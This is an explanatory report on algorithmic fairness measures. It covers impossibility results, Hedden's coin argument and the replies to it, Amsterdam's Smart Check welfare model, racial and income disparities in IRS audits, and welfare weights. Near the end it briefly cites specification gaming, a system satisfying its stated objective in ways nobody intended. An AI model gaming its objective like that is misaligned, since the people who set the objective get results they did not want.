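The measures cannot all be equal at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. One measure can still improve without making another worse, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. If developers improved the model in the worked example so that, in both groups, it caught 80% of true cases and 80% of its flags were right, the false positive rates would fall to 20% and 5%. The gap between them would halve, the other two measures would stay equal, and fewer innocent people in each group would face a check.

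Some pairs of fairness measures can both be satisfied even when base rates differ. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagines 600 white and 200 Black prisoners, of whom 48% and 70% reoffend. His model rates half of each group as high-risk, and in both groups 90% of those it rates high-risk reoffend, so it satisfies statistical parity and has equal false discovery rates. However, its false positive rates are about 10% for white prisoners and 17% for Black prisoners.

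Calibration can also coexist with equal false positive and false negative rates, as a researcher's blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), explains. For example, take the same two groups of 1,000 and a model that flags everyone with a score above 0.4:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, and their score | 500 with a score of 0.8 | 320 with a score of 0.5 |
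| True cases among them | 400 | 160 |
| People not flagged, and their score | 500 with a score of 0.2 | 680 with a score of about 0.06 |
| True cases among them | 100 | 40 |

Every score matches the frequency of true cases, and both error rates are 20% in both groups. But the false discovery rate is 20% in group A and 50% in group B, because the flagged people in group B have lower scores. This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' result, because their second and third conditions compare average scores rather than the share of people above a threshold.

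The theorems would rule out an unbiased program only if such a program had to satisfy every measure. Hedden quotes one scholar who concluded from them that "There is no such thing as an unbiased program." The theorems do not make fairness incoherent either, just as promising remains a coherent practice even though someone who has made two promises may be unable to keep both. Green and Hu, quoted in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, say it is "mistaking the map for the territory" to treat a conflict between statistics as showing that fairness is impossible.

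### Hedden's argument from coins

Hedden tries to narrow the list by asking which measures fairness requires. If a perfectly fair model can violate a measure, fairness does not require that measure. The fairness of real models is too controversial for this test, so he invents a model.

Each person in a population receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is biased and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. Hedden's model uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

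Hedden considers this model perfectly fair. It does not use information about which room people are in and relies only on the coin's bias, which is the relevant fact and has nothing to do with the room. No other method would predict better. He then supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
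| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |

The model satisfies calibration but violates the other ten measures on Hedden's list, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. If these differences are not unfair to people in either room, then none of the ten measures is necessary for fairness.

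That leaves calibration, and Hedden gives a separate reason to accept it. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance in one group and a 50% chance in another, anyone using the scores would have to interpret them differently depending on a person's group. He does not think calibration is enough to make a model fair, since fairness might also forbid the use of race as an input. He also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of some other unfairness.

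Hedden's conclusion concerns predictions, and people can use a fair prediction unfairly. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports Mayson and Grant's observation that extra false positives among Black inmates seem unfair if a high score leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. Hedden can agree, and he suggests that the remedy may be to change society or use different thresholds for different groups instead of altering the model. A government that adopts a calibrated model must therefore still decide whether its use of the scores is fair.

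### Replies to Hedden

Some philosophers treat error rates as evidence of unfairness. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives because it reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse, and fairness requires making the same judgement for every group. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly rated about 1.5 Black defendants as higher risk for every Black reoffender it missed, compared with 0.76 for white defendants. Hellman would regard this difference as suggestive but not proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Babic and Johnson King (2025) also use the ratio as evidence of whether the people responsible care equally about each group. These views are compatible with Hedden's, but they give auditors a reason to keep reporting error rates.

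*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) argues that conclusions about predictions for coins may not hold for predictions about people. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, and someone could check it by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can measure a defendant's risk by releasing him many times, so COMPAS has to estimate it from other people's records. Viganò and colleagues think this infringes a right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations may outweigh that right. In their view, predictions of this kind may therefore have to meet extra conditions, such as equal error rates, that do not apply to coins. They object that Hedden cannot rule out such conditions for people by showing that fair predictions about coins need not meet them.

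Hedden's paper contains a partial answer. He also imagines randomly assigning the people scored by any calibrated model of reoffending or loan default to the two rooms. The error rates could again differ between the rooms, but the model would still not be unfair to anyone because of their room. Such a model could rely on other people's records, as COMPAS does. The right to be treated as an individual is also hard to define. Binns cites Schauer's argument that even a job applicant's test result predicts performance only through a generalisation about people with similar results.

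Hedden accepts that his rooms differ from races, because rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how people's coins land. He thinks such simplifications are harmless, since one fair model that violates a measure is enough to show that fairness in general does not require satisfying it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes the views of several philosophers who think the history matters. Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it for that group without making its predictions for others unreasonably worse. Grant points to people in poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan but have few ways to show a lender that they differ from their neighbours, which can happen even when their scores are perfectly calibrated. These arguments do not refute Hedden's narrow claim, but they give a reason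 to worry about unequal error rates between real social groups that does not apply to rooms.

Calibration has critics too. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and Hu (2025) argues that only a perfect model can be calibrated for all of them. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A high rating was therefore weaker evidence about a woman than about a man. Eva (2022) responds by considering only socially significant groups, so someone has to decide which groups those are. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether calibration is necessary. People do not usually call a hiring process unfair merely because it lacks calibration, and the paper finds no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

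Defenders of equal error rates also have difficulty explaining why fairness requires them. Holm (2022) tried to derive such measures from a principle of the philosopher John Broome. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the principle concerns the chances of actual individuals, which group measures do not equalise. In the worked example, group A's false positive rate would be 40% even if 200 of its innocent members were certain to be flagged and the other 300 were certain not to be.

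A more conciliatory proposal, from Beigang (2023) in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, uses a statistical method called matching to modify both equal error rates and equal false discovery rates so that they no longer conflict. An analyst might pair each Black defendant with a white defendant of the same age and criminal record, then compare error rates within the matched sample. If the matched features capture everything relevant to risk, the two matched groups have the same expected base rate, which removes the usual source of conflict. Hedden's model, which gives the same score to people with identical coins in different rooms, would also satisfy the modified criteria.

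Matching requires deciding which features to match. If police stop Black teenagers more often, matching defendants by their arrest records removes the effect of those stops from the comparison. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whom the *Stanford Encyclopedia* discusses, go further and deny that analysts can separate race or sex from the social circumstances that partly make them up. On their view, no two people differ only in race. But Weinberger thinks analysts can isolate the effect of race by studying the signals of race that a decision-maker receives. Beigang's proposal removes the mathematical conflict only after someone has taken a position on questions like these.

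### Rival assumptions about the data

Using the formulas also requires knowing who the true cases are. Computer scientists have named two opposing assumptions about whether records show this. "What you see is what you get" means that the records preserve the real differences between people that matter for the task. "We're all equal" means that the groups are essentially the same, so a gap in the records reflects bias in how institutions produced them. Some people hold the second assumption as a policy rather than a factual belief. They accept that the groups differ but attribute the difference to things like bad schools, and think decisions should not penalize anyone for it.

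Suppose a university selects students by their test results. If the results accurately reflect ability, it is fair to treat applicants with similar results similarly, and unfair to adjust the results to admit the same share of each group. If expensive tutoring has distorted the results, treating similar results similarly repeats the distortion, while admitting equal shares corrects it. No procedure is guaranteed to be fair under both assumptions. The university cannot tell from the results which assumption is right, because their accuracy is in dispute.

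This problem affects error rates as much as statistical parity. Return to the worked example and suppose that group B's real base rate is also 50%, but the authorities have recorded only 200 of its 500 true cases. If the model flags the 300 unrecorded cases as often as it flags people who really are innocent, the figures for group B change:

| | Group A | Group B, from the records | Group B, in reality |
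|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| True cases caught | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 10% |

An auditor who relied on the records would report that the model catches true cases equally well in both groups, when it actually catches them twice as often in group A. The COMPAS figures could mislead in the same way because they count arrests. If police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, ProPublica's base rates and error rates are distorted, and so is the evidence that COMPAS is calibrated.

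### Different rules for different goods

If no single measure captures fairness, a government might look to political philosophy for help in choosing one. Binns surveys egalitarian theories and concludes that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for several of their concerns. Egalitarians disagree about what people should have equal amounts of, such as welfare, resources, or the ability to do worthwhile things, and some care most about equal political status. The choice among these views affects how much a mistake matters, because losing the same sum of money can damage one person's life much more than another's.

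Luck egalitarians think that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their bad luck. They would object to COMPAS for using information about defendants' families and neighbourhoods, whatever its error rates. Elizabeth Anderson criticises this theory for abandoning people who choose to care for dependants instead of earning a wage. A similar worry applies to someone who stays in a high-crime area to help the community and gets a worse score as a result. Other egalitarians focus on how an inequality came about, which here means asking why base rates differ.

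Leben links moral principles to statistical measures. Someone who thinks people should be punished as they deserve might require equal treatment of prisoners with the same convictions, and rule out their parents' education as a predictor even if it is very accurate. A libertarian, in Leben's account, accepts a model that preserves existing inequalities but not one that enlarges them, so a gap in error rates should be no bigger than the gap in base rates. COMPAS would fail even this undemanding test, because its false positive rates differed by 21 percentage points and the base rates by 12. Leben also discusses Aequitas, an auditing toolkit with guidance to compare false positive rates when a model is used to punish people and false negative rates when it is used to help them.

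The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers a reason why the right measure might vary. In his theory of complex equality, how each social good should be distributed depends on what it means to the community that shares it. A community that understands health care as something people need should distribute it by need. Walzer calls it tyranny when success in one sphere of life, such as making money, brings someone advantages in another where it should not count.

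Binns applies this idea to fairness measures. Getting a job can fairly depend on a test of talent or effort, but the right to vote should not. Measures that allow for differences in qualifications may therefore suit hiring and insurance. Statistical parity may suit airport checks better, since searching one group more than others damages social solidarity.

In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, Wielinga considers a model that flags people on unemployment benefit for fraud inspections. People should receive social security according to need, and wrongly withholding it does serious harm. Wielinga concludes that the agency should minimise wrongful flags in every group and, as an approximation, balance their rates between groups. Without the requirement to minimise wrongful flags, the agency could balance the rates by wrongly flagging more people in the better-treated group.

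Walzer's theory assumes that a community agrees on what its goods mean, which Wielinga admits is doubtful in a large and diverse society. Some people see unemployment benefit as a response to need, and others as insurance that workers have earned. The theory also offers more guidance on wealth and education than on race or sex, which are not goods that anyone distributes. A single decision can also distribute several goods. A fraud inspection may delay money that a claimant needs, which is a reason to compare false positive rates across groups, but it also places the claimant under suspicion. If suspicion is a burden that all groups should share equally, as at an airport, the same inspections should satisfy statistical parity.

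## How governments have chosen a fairness measure

Philosophical argument does not narrow the fairness measures down to one, so a public body that wants to check its model has to choose. Amsterdam chose a measure for a model that screened welfare applications, then retrained the model to satisfy it. In the United States, researchers found that how tax audits are distributed across races and income groups depends heavily on which kind of underpayment the tax authority looks for. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compares two figures between groups and publishes some of the results.

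### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the city's attempt to design a fairer algorithm, through interviews with Smart Check's developers and opponents.

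A caseworker in Amsterdam normally reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Payments may stop in the meantime, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening. It hoped the model would flag fewer applications, with errors in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

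The city used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can reveal someone's ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", and set the score threshold at 0.56.

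People would still make the decisions after the model flagged a case. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate if the flag seemed justified, and an employee of another department would decide on the benefit.

### Four results for one model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using figures that the city calculated for the journalists. The first version produced these results:

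| Fairness measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for | Value it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch | Every group should face the same scrutiny |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch | A flag should be equally reliable for everyone |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch | Every group should bear the same burden of mistaken flags |
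| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch | People who did nothing wrong should face the same risk of a flag |

Three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because the model's flags on them were wrong more often.

The false positive share is the share of applicants flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that it still wrongly flagged a larger share of them.

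The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that no group should bear more of this harm than another. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure reflected the model's efficiency too much and its overall effect on vulnerable groups too little. That description is open to challenge, because a Dutch applicant could reasonably complain that investigators were acting on weaker evidence in cases like his, which is also a complaint about fairness.

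The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for city staff, reaches the same measure using a decision tree from Aequitas, the auditing toolkit that Leben discusses. An official first decides whether to compare how often the model selects people or how often it makes mistakes. If the concern is mistakes and the model's consequences are punitive, the official then chooses whose position to consider. The tree leads to the false positive share if the official considers everyone in a group, the false discovery rate if they consider those flagged, and the false positive rate if they consider those who should not be flagged.

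The handbook also gives a practical reason to use the false positive share. An analyst needs only the number of mistaken flags and the size of the group. Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged people who did nothing wrong, which a city rarely knows.

The tree's result still depends on the answers officials give. One question is whether they trust the labels in their data, and answering no leads to counterfactual fairness. The handbook says that most datasets have trustworthy labels, but the city admitted that its labelling for Smart Check was open to subjective interpretation. The handbook also gives the wrong formula for equalised odds. The formula should compare both true and false positive rates across groups, but it gives the share of flags that are correct, so an analyst who copied it would be testing a different idea of fairness.

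### What an equal false positive share would mean

Lighthouse Reports sometimes uses one name for both the false positive share and the false positive rate, but only the share counts everyone in the group. If *p* is the base rate, then:

false positive share = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

The figures for the first model imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have faced a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. This gap would remain because the city's measure divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, and the group with the higher base rate has a smaller share of people who have done nothing wrong.

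This difference shrinks when few people have done anything wrong. With base rates of 5% and 8%, for example, an equal false positive share of 10% would give false positive rates of 10.5% and 10.9%. If most ordinary applicants made no serious error, the choice between the two measures would therefore matter much less among them than it did in the data behind these results.

### The objections of the benefit recipients' council

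In autumn 2021 city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Its members remained unpersuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council also wrote that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

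The council raised three objections, according to the City of Amsterdam's overview of the project. It considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk. It thought the city was intruding too far into applicants' privacy to find a small number of irregularities. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers responded by removing age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and by taking more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. But no fairness measure could settle the objections about privacy and control. A model with identical error rates for every group would still process every applicant's data, and residents might still have no say in whether the city used the model.

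The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council opposed Smart Check partly because it might discriminate. She also said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

### Reweighting and the pilot

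The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

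The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few public bodies do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. Suppose the data contained 100 people from each group, and investigators had found problems with 60 non-Western applicants and 40 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, each group contributes about 50 problem cases. Among the cases without problems, the developers would count non-Western applicants more and Western ones less. The model would then be less likely to associate characteristics common among non-Western applicants with problems.

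On the test data, the correction made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that fairness between nationalities would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

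The impossibility theorems only rule out equality on all the measures at once. They do not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. For example, Amsterdam's own figures show that if the city had cancelled 22.5% of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, it would have flagged 41% of those applicants instead of 53%. Their false positive share would have matched that of Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 percentage points to 8, with no change in the false discovery rates. However, the city would have found 46% of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation instead of 59%, and would have treated applicants differently because of their nationality.

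The city went ahead with a live pilot and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. Accounts date the pilot to different months between April and August 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

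The city's overview is more favourable, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The less favourable account has better support, because Lighthouse Reports had detailed results from the pilot and the overview gives no figures. According to both accounts, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

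De Koning wanted about another year to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The public register lists Smart Check as out of use. Caseworkers are doing the screening again, although the city's own analysis had found bias in their decisions too.

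### What caused the failure

The choice of fairness measure determined what the developers tried to fix. If they had chosen the false discovery rate, they would have started by trying to make flags on Dutch applicants more reliable. The choice did not cause the reversal in the pilot, because the city had aimed for equal false positive shares and did not get them. The choice of groups also mattered, since the developers corrected for nationality and left other differences alone.

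The training data were a separate problem because they came from past investigations, and so covered only people the city had already decided to investigate. Any bias in the investigators' judgement would also have passed into the labels, and none of the four measures could have revealed it.

The threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. More than half the cases in the training data were "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Suppose that exactly half the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and that nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real chance of only about 9%:

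(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096, and 0.096 / 1.096 ≈ 9%

The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with a 56% chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

One possible explanation is drift, meaning that the applicants had changed since the city collected its data, or that the same characteristics no longer predicted the same problems, though nobody has shown that this happened. Chance may also have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The same relative gap would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more mistaken flags.

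### Race and American tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax authority, does not record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The main data covered about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year, and results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018.

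The researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then used two methods to estimate the racial gap in audit rates. They weighted each return by that probability, which tends to understate the gap, and fitted a straight line to the relationship between the probability and the audit rate, which tends to overstate it. Under their assumptions, the true gap lies between the two results. They checked those assumptions against records in which people had stated their own race.

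Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting claimants. The table compares their results with the IRS's actual audit rates. The rows based on true amounts assume the IRS knew in advance what each audit would find.

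| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Looking for overclaimed credits leads to more audits of Black claimants than looking for all unpaid tax. The claimants who underreport the most tax are disproportionately not Black, and they often appear eligible for the credit because they hide substantial business income. Black claimants' returns appear more likely to break the rules on claiming children, which leads to larger overclaims of credits.

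The IRS keeps the details of its audit selection confidential, but it says publicly that its main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits. Federal budget officials had made these credits a high priority because of the risk of improper payments, and checking them by mail is cheap. Elzayn and colleagues found that targeting all unpaid tax would make each audit more expensive but uncover more underreporting. The IRS could still defend its focus if it thought that a dollar wrongly claimed as a benefit was worse than a dollar of hidden income. That value judgement does not involve race, but it has a large effect on the racial gap.

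### Income and American tax audits

Most fairness measures concern horizontal equity, the idea that similar people should be treated similarly. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studies vertical equity, the idea that people who differ in relevant ways should be treated appropriately differently. Random audits from 2010 to 2014 showed that higher earners were more likely to underreport their tax, yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than almost anyone except those earning nearly $1 million.

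The researchers trained models on these random audits and used each model to choose 0.644% of taxpayers for audit, the average audit rate in those years. Some models predicted the probability that a taxpayer had underreported by more than $200, and others predicted the amount. The researchers also tried adding fairness constraints across ten income groups. The table shows results for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

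| Prediction | Constraint across income groups | Revenue found | Audits of compliant taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Probability | Statistical parity | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Probability | Audit equal shares of underreporters | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Probability | Audit equal shares of underreporters, and equal shares of compliant taxpayers | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
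| Probability | Audit rate never falls as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
| Amount | None | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

The unconstrained probability model rarely selected compliant taxpayers for audit, but it concentrated on lower-middle and middle incomes and selected no one from the top 20%. Underreporting was easier to predict in the middle of the income range. A simpler model, similar to earlier IRS models, selected more high earners, and its audits brought in about twice as much revenue.

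The standard fairness constraints did not work well. They usually cover all of a model's predictions, but the IRS can audit only the highest-ranked taxpayers. Even the model trained for statistical parity did not select every income group equally for audit once the researchers limited the number of audits.

Predicting the amount, without any constraint, moved audits towards high earners and more than tripled revenue. But 23.3% of these audits fell on compliant taxpayers (the overall false discovery rate). Someone who cares most about not auditing compliant people could prefer the probability model, even though it does not select the richest taxpayers. Black and colleagues do not claim that audit rates must always rise with income, since a full analysis would include the burden on taxpayers and how well audits deter cheating.

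Audit costs complicate the choice. An audit in the highest income group could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. When the researchers replaced the limit on the number of audits with a $125 million budget and chose the audits with the best return per dollar, almost all of them fell on people with lower incomes. These audits are cheap partly because the IRS conducts them by letter and treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC audits by mail in which up to 75% went against the taxpayer because the mail was undeliverable or the taxpayer didn't reply or replied inadequately. Auditing poor people therefore looks efficient partly because of how the IRS chose to treat them.

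### The Department for Work and Pensions

DWP's two comparisons for Universal Credit advances correspond to measures in the Amsterdam table. Comparing the share of requests flagged in each group tests statistical parity, and the share of flags that staff confirm is one minus the false discovery rate. Amsterdam's handbook describes an American rule of thumb similar to DWP's cut-offs of 0.80 and 1.25. The rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination, but the handbook advises staff to set their own limits for each model.

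Applying DWP's method to Amsterdam's first model gives a mixed result. With Dutch applicants as the comparison group, the ratio for the share of applicants flagged is 1.53, well outside DWP's range. The ratio for the share of flags that were correct is 1.10, which is inside it. An official could therefore report a notable difference between the groups on the first measure but not on the second.

DWP's model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff refused flagged requests from both groups at the same rate. If those refusals were correct, the false discovery rates were equal, so the false positive share was higher for non-UK nationals, in the same ratio as the share flagged. Amsterdam would have counted this gap as bias under its chosen measure, but DWP chose to keep its model running.

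The three cases also differ in who chose the comparison and how much the public could learn about it:

| | Amsterdam | American tax audits | Universal Credit advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measure | City officials | Outside researchers working with the Treasury and IRS | The Cabinet Office recommended the method, and DWP set the comparison group and cut-offs |
| Main groups compared | Gender, age, nationality and migration background | Black and other taxpayers, and ten income groups | Age groups, and UK and non-UK nationals |
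| What the public can see | A bias report, plus code and results released to journalists | The studies, but not the full IRS selection method | The assessment, but few technical details |

In its public register entry, Amsterdam said that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, but it did not name the measure behind this claim. Journalists could test the claim because the city gave them confusion matrices for eight ways of dividing applicants. Anyone with these matrices can also calculate the measures the city did not choose. When the city reran the analysis, it reproduced its main findings but not all of its earlier results. The researchers who studied American audits could not publish everything they saw of the IRS's method, so readers have to rely on their simulations to judge how the IRS's choices affect different groups.

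## Writing trade-offs into weights and thresholds

Amsterdam wanted its model to find mistaken claims, spare honest applicants an investigation and treat nationalities alike, but progress on one aim could set back another. An official can settle such trade-offs case by case without stating them. Developers find it harder to leave them unstated, because a model needs an objective function, a quantity it maximises or minimises, which fixes how much of one aim is worth giving up for another.

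### The case for a stated objective

*"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (Coyle and Weller, 2020) observes that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that policymakers had left implicit. People who welcome this note that officials already trade one aim against another, often inconsistently and without leaving a record. Once the trade-off is a number, a legislature can debate it and a critic can calculate the effect of a different number. Coyle's *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings, reports that some scholars think a bail algorithm could be required to grant bail to equal proportions of each group and still outperform judges.

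Coyle's main example is the algorithm that set British pupils' grades when the pandemic stopped exams. Teachers predicted grades and ranked the pupils in each class. The algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's past grades, so it marked down excellent pupils at schools with poor records. It left out small classes, which protected many private schools. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly. Coyle thinks that if it had, statisticians might have warned it of the consequences. After a few days of uproar, the government gave pupils the grades their teachers had predicted instead.

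The example supports stating objectives early, but Coyle also sees a drawback. People with different aims can often agree on a policy because they don't have to settle which aim comes first. A government can write rules for emergency business loans without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back. If it automates the decision, it has to choose one aim or weight them both. Coyle doubts that being open about objectives will resolve conflicts where people distrust the police or the welfare office.

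Formalising can also hide a choice. Narayanan argues that recasting redistribution as a technical problem removes it from public view, even though how strongly to correct a disparity is still a political decision. Publishing the objective would partly answer this complaint. *Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* distinguishes three ways that values enter a model: the formulation of the problem, judgements about which errors are worth risking, and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way nobody intended. According to the paper, disclosure after the fact works well only for problem formulation, and specification gaming causes difficulty even for developers who try to state their values in advance.

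### Welfare functions and welfare weights

Economists have long put numbers on trade-offs between people. A social welfare function combines everyone's circumstances into one figure, so that an analyst can rank policies by it. A common version adds up each person's utility, or wellbeing, and assumes that utility depends on income *y* in the same way for everyone:

W = Σ u(yᵢ), where u(y) = y^(1 − η) / (1 − η), or log y if η = 1

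The Greek letter η (eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as a person gets richer. The slope of u is y^(−η), which is the value of one more pound to someone with income *y*. Dividing it by the same slope at the median income gives a welfare weight, which states how much a unit of benefit to one person counts against the same unit to another:

welfare weight = (median income / own income)^η

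Suppose a council can give £100 to someone on half the median income or £180 to someone on the median. The second person's weight is always 1, and the first person's is 2^η. If η = 0, both weights are 1 and the £180 counts for more. If η = 1, the £100 counts as £200, which is more than the £180. The two options are equal when η is about 0.85.

Economists can inform the choice of η by estimating how fast extra money loses value to people. They have several techniques for this, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. But an estimate of 1.3 describes people's utility, and using it as a welfare weight also requires the moral premise that a government should maximise the sum of utility. Someone could accept the estimate and still set η at 0 for road-building or pollution rules because they think redistribution belongs in the tax system.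 Someone else might choose 2 because they think badly-off people have a stronger claim even to an equal gain in wellbeing. More data would not settle their disagreement, since both already accept the estimate.

### Official weights in Britain and the United States

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance for departments on appraising spending and regulation, sets η at 1.3. It compares a group's median income with the national median, after adjusting for household size and make-up. Analysts who apply weights must show the unweighted result beside the weighted one.

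The Treasury's discounting guidance assumes a similar number, 1.0, to compare people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer. The independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, recommended using 1.25 for both purposes. It gave a plausible range of 1 to 1.5 and proposed a single figure partly for simplicity.

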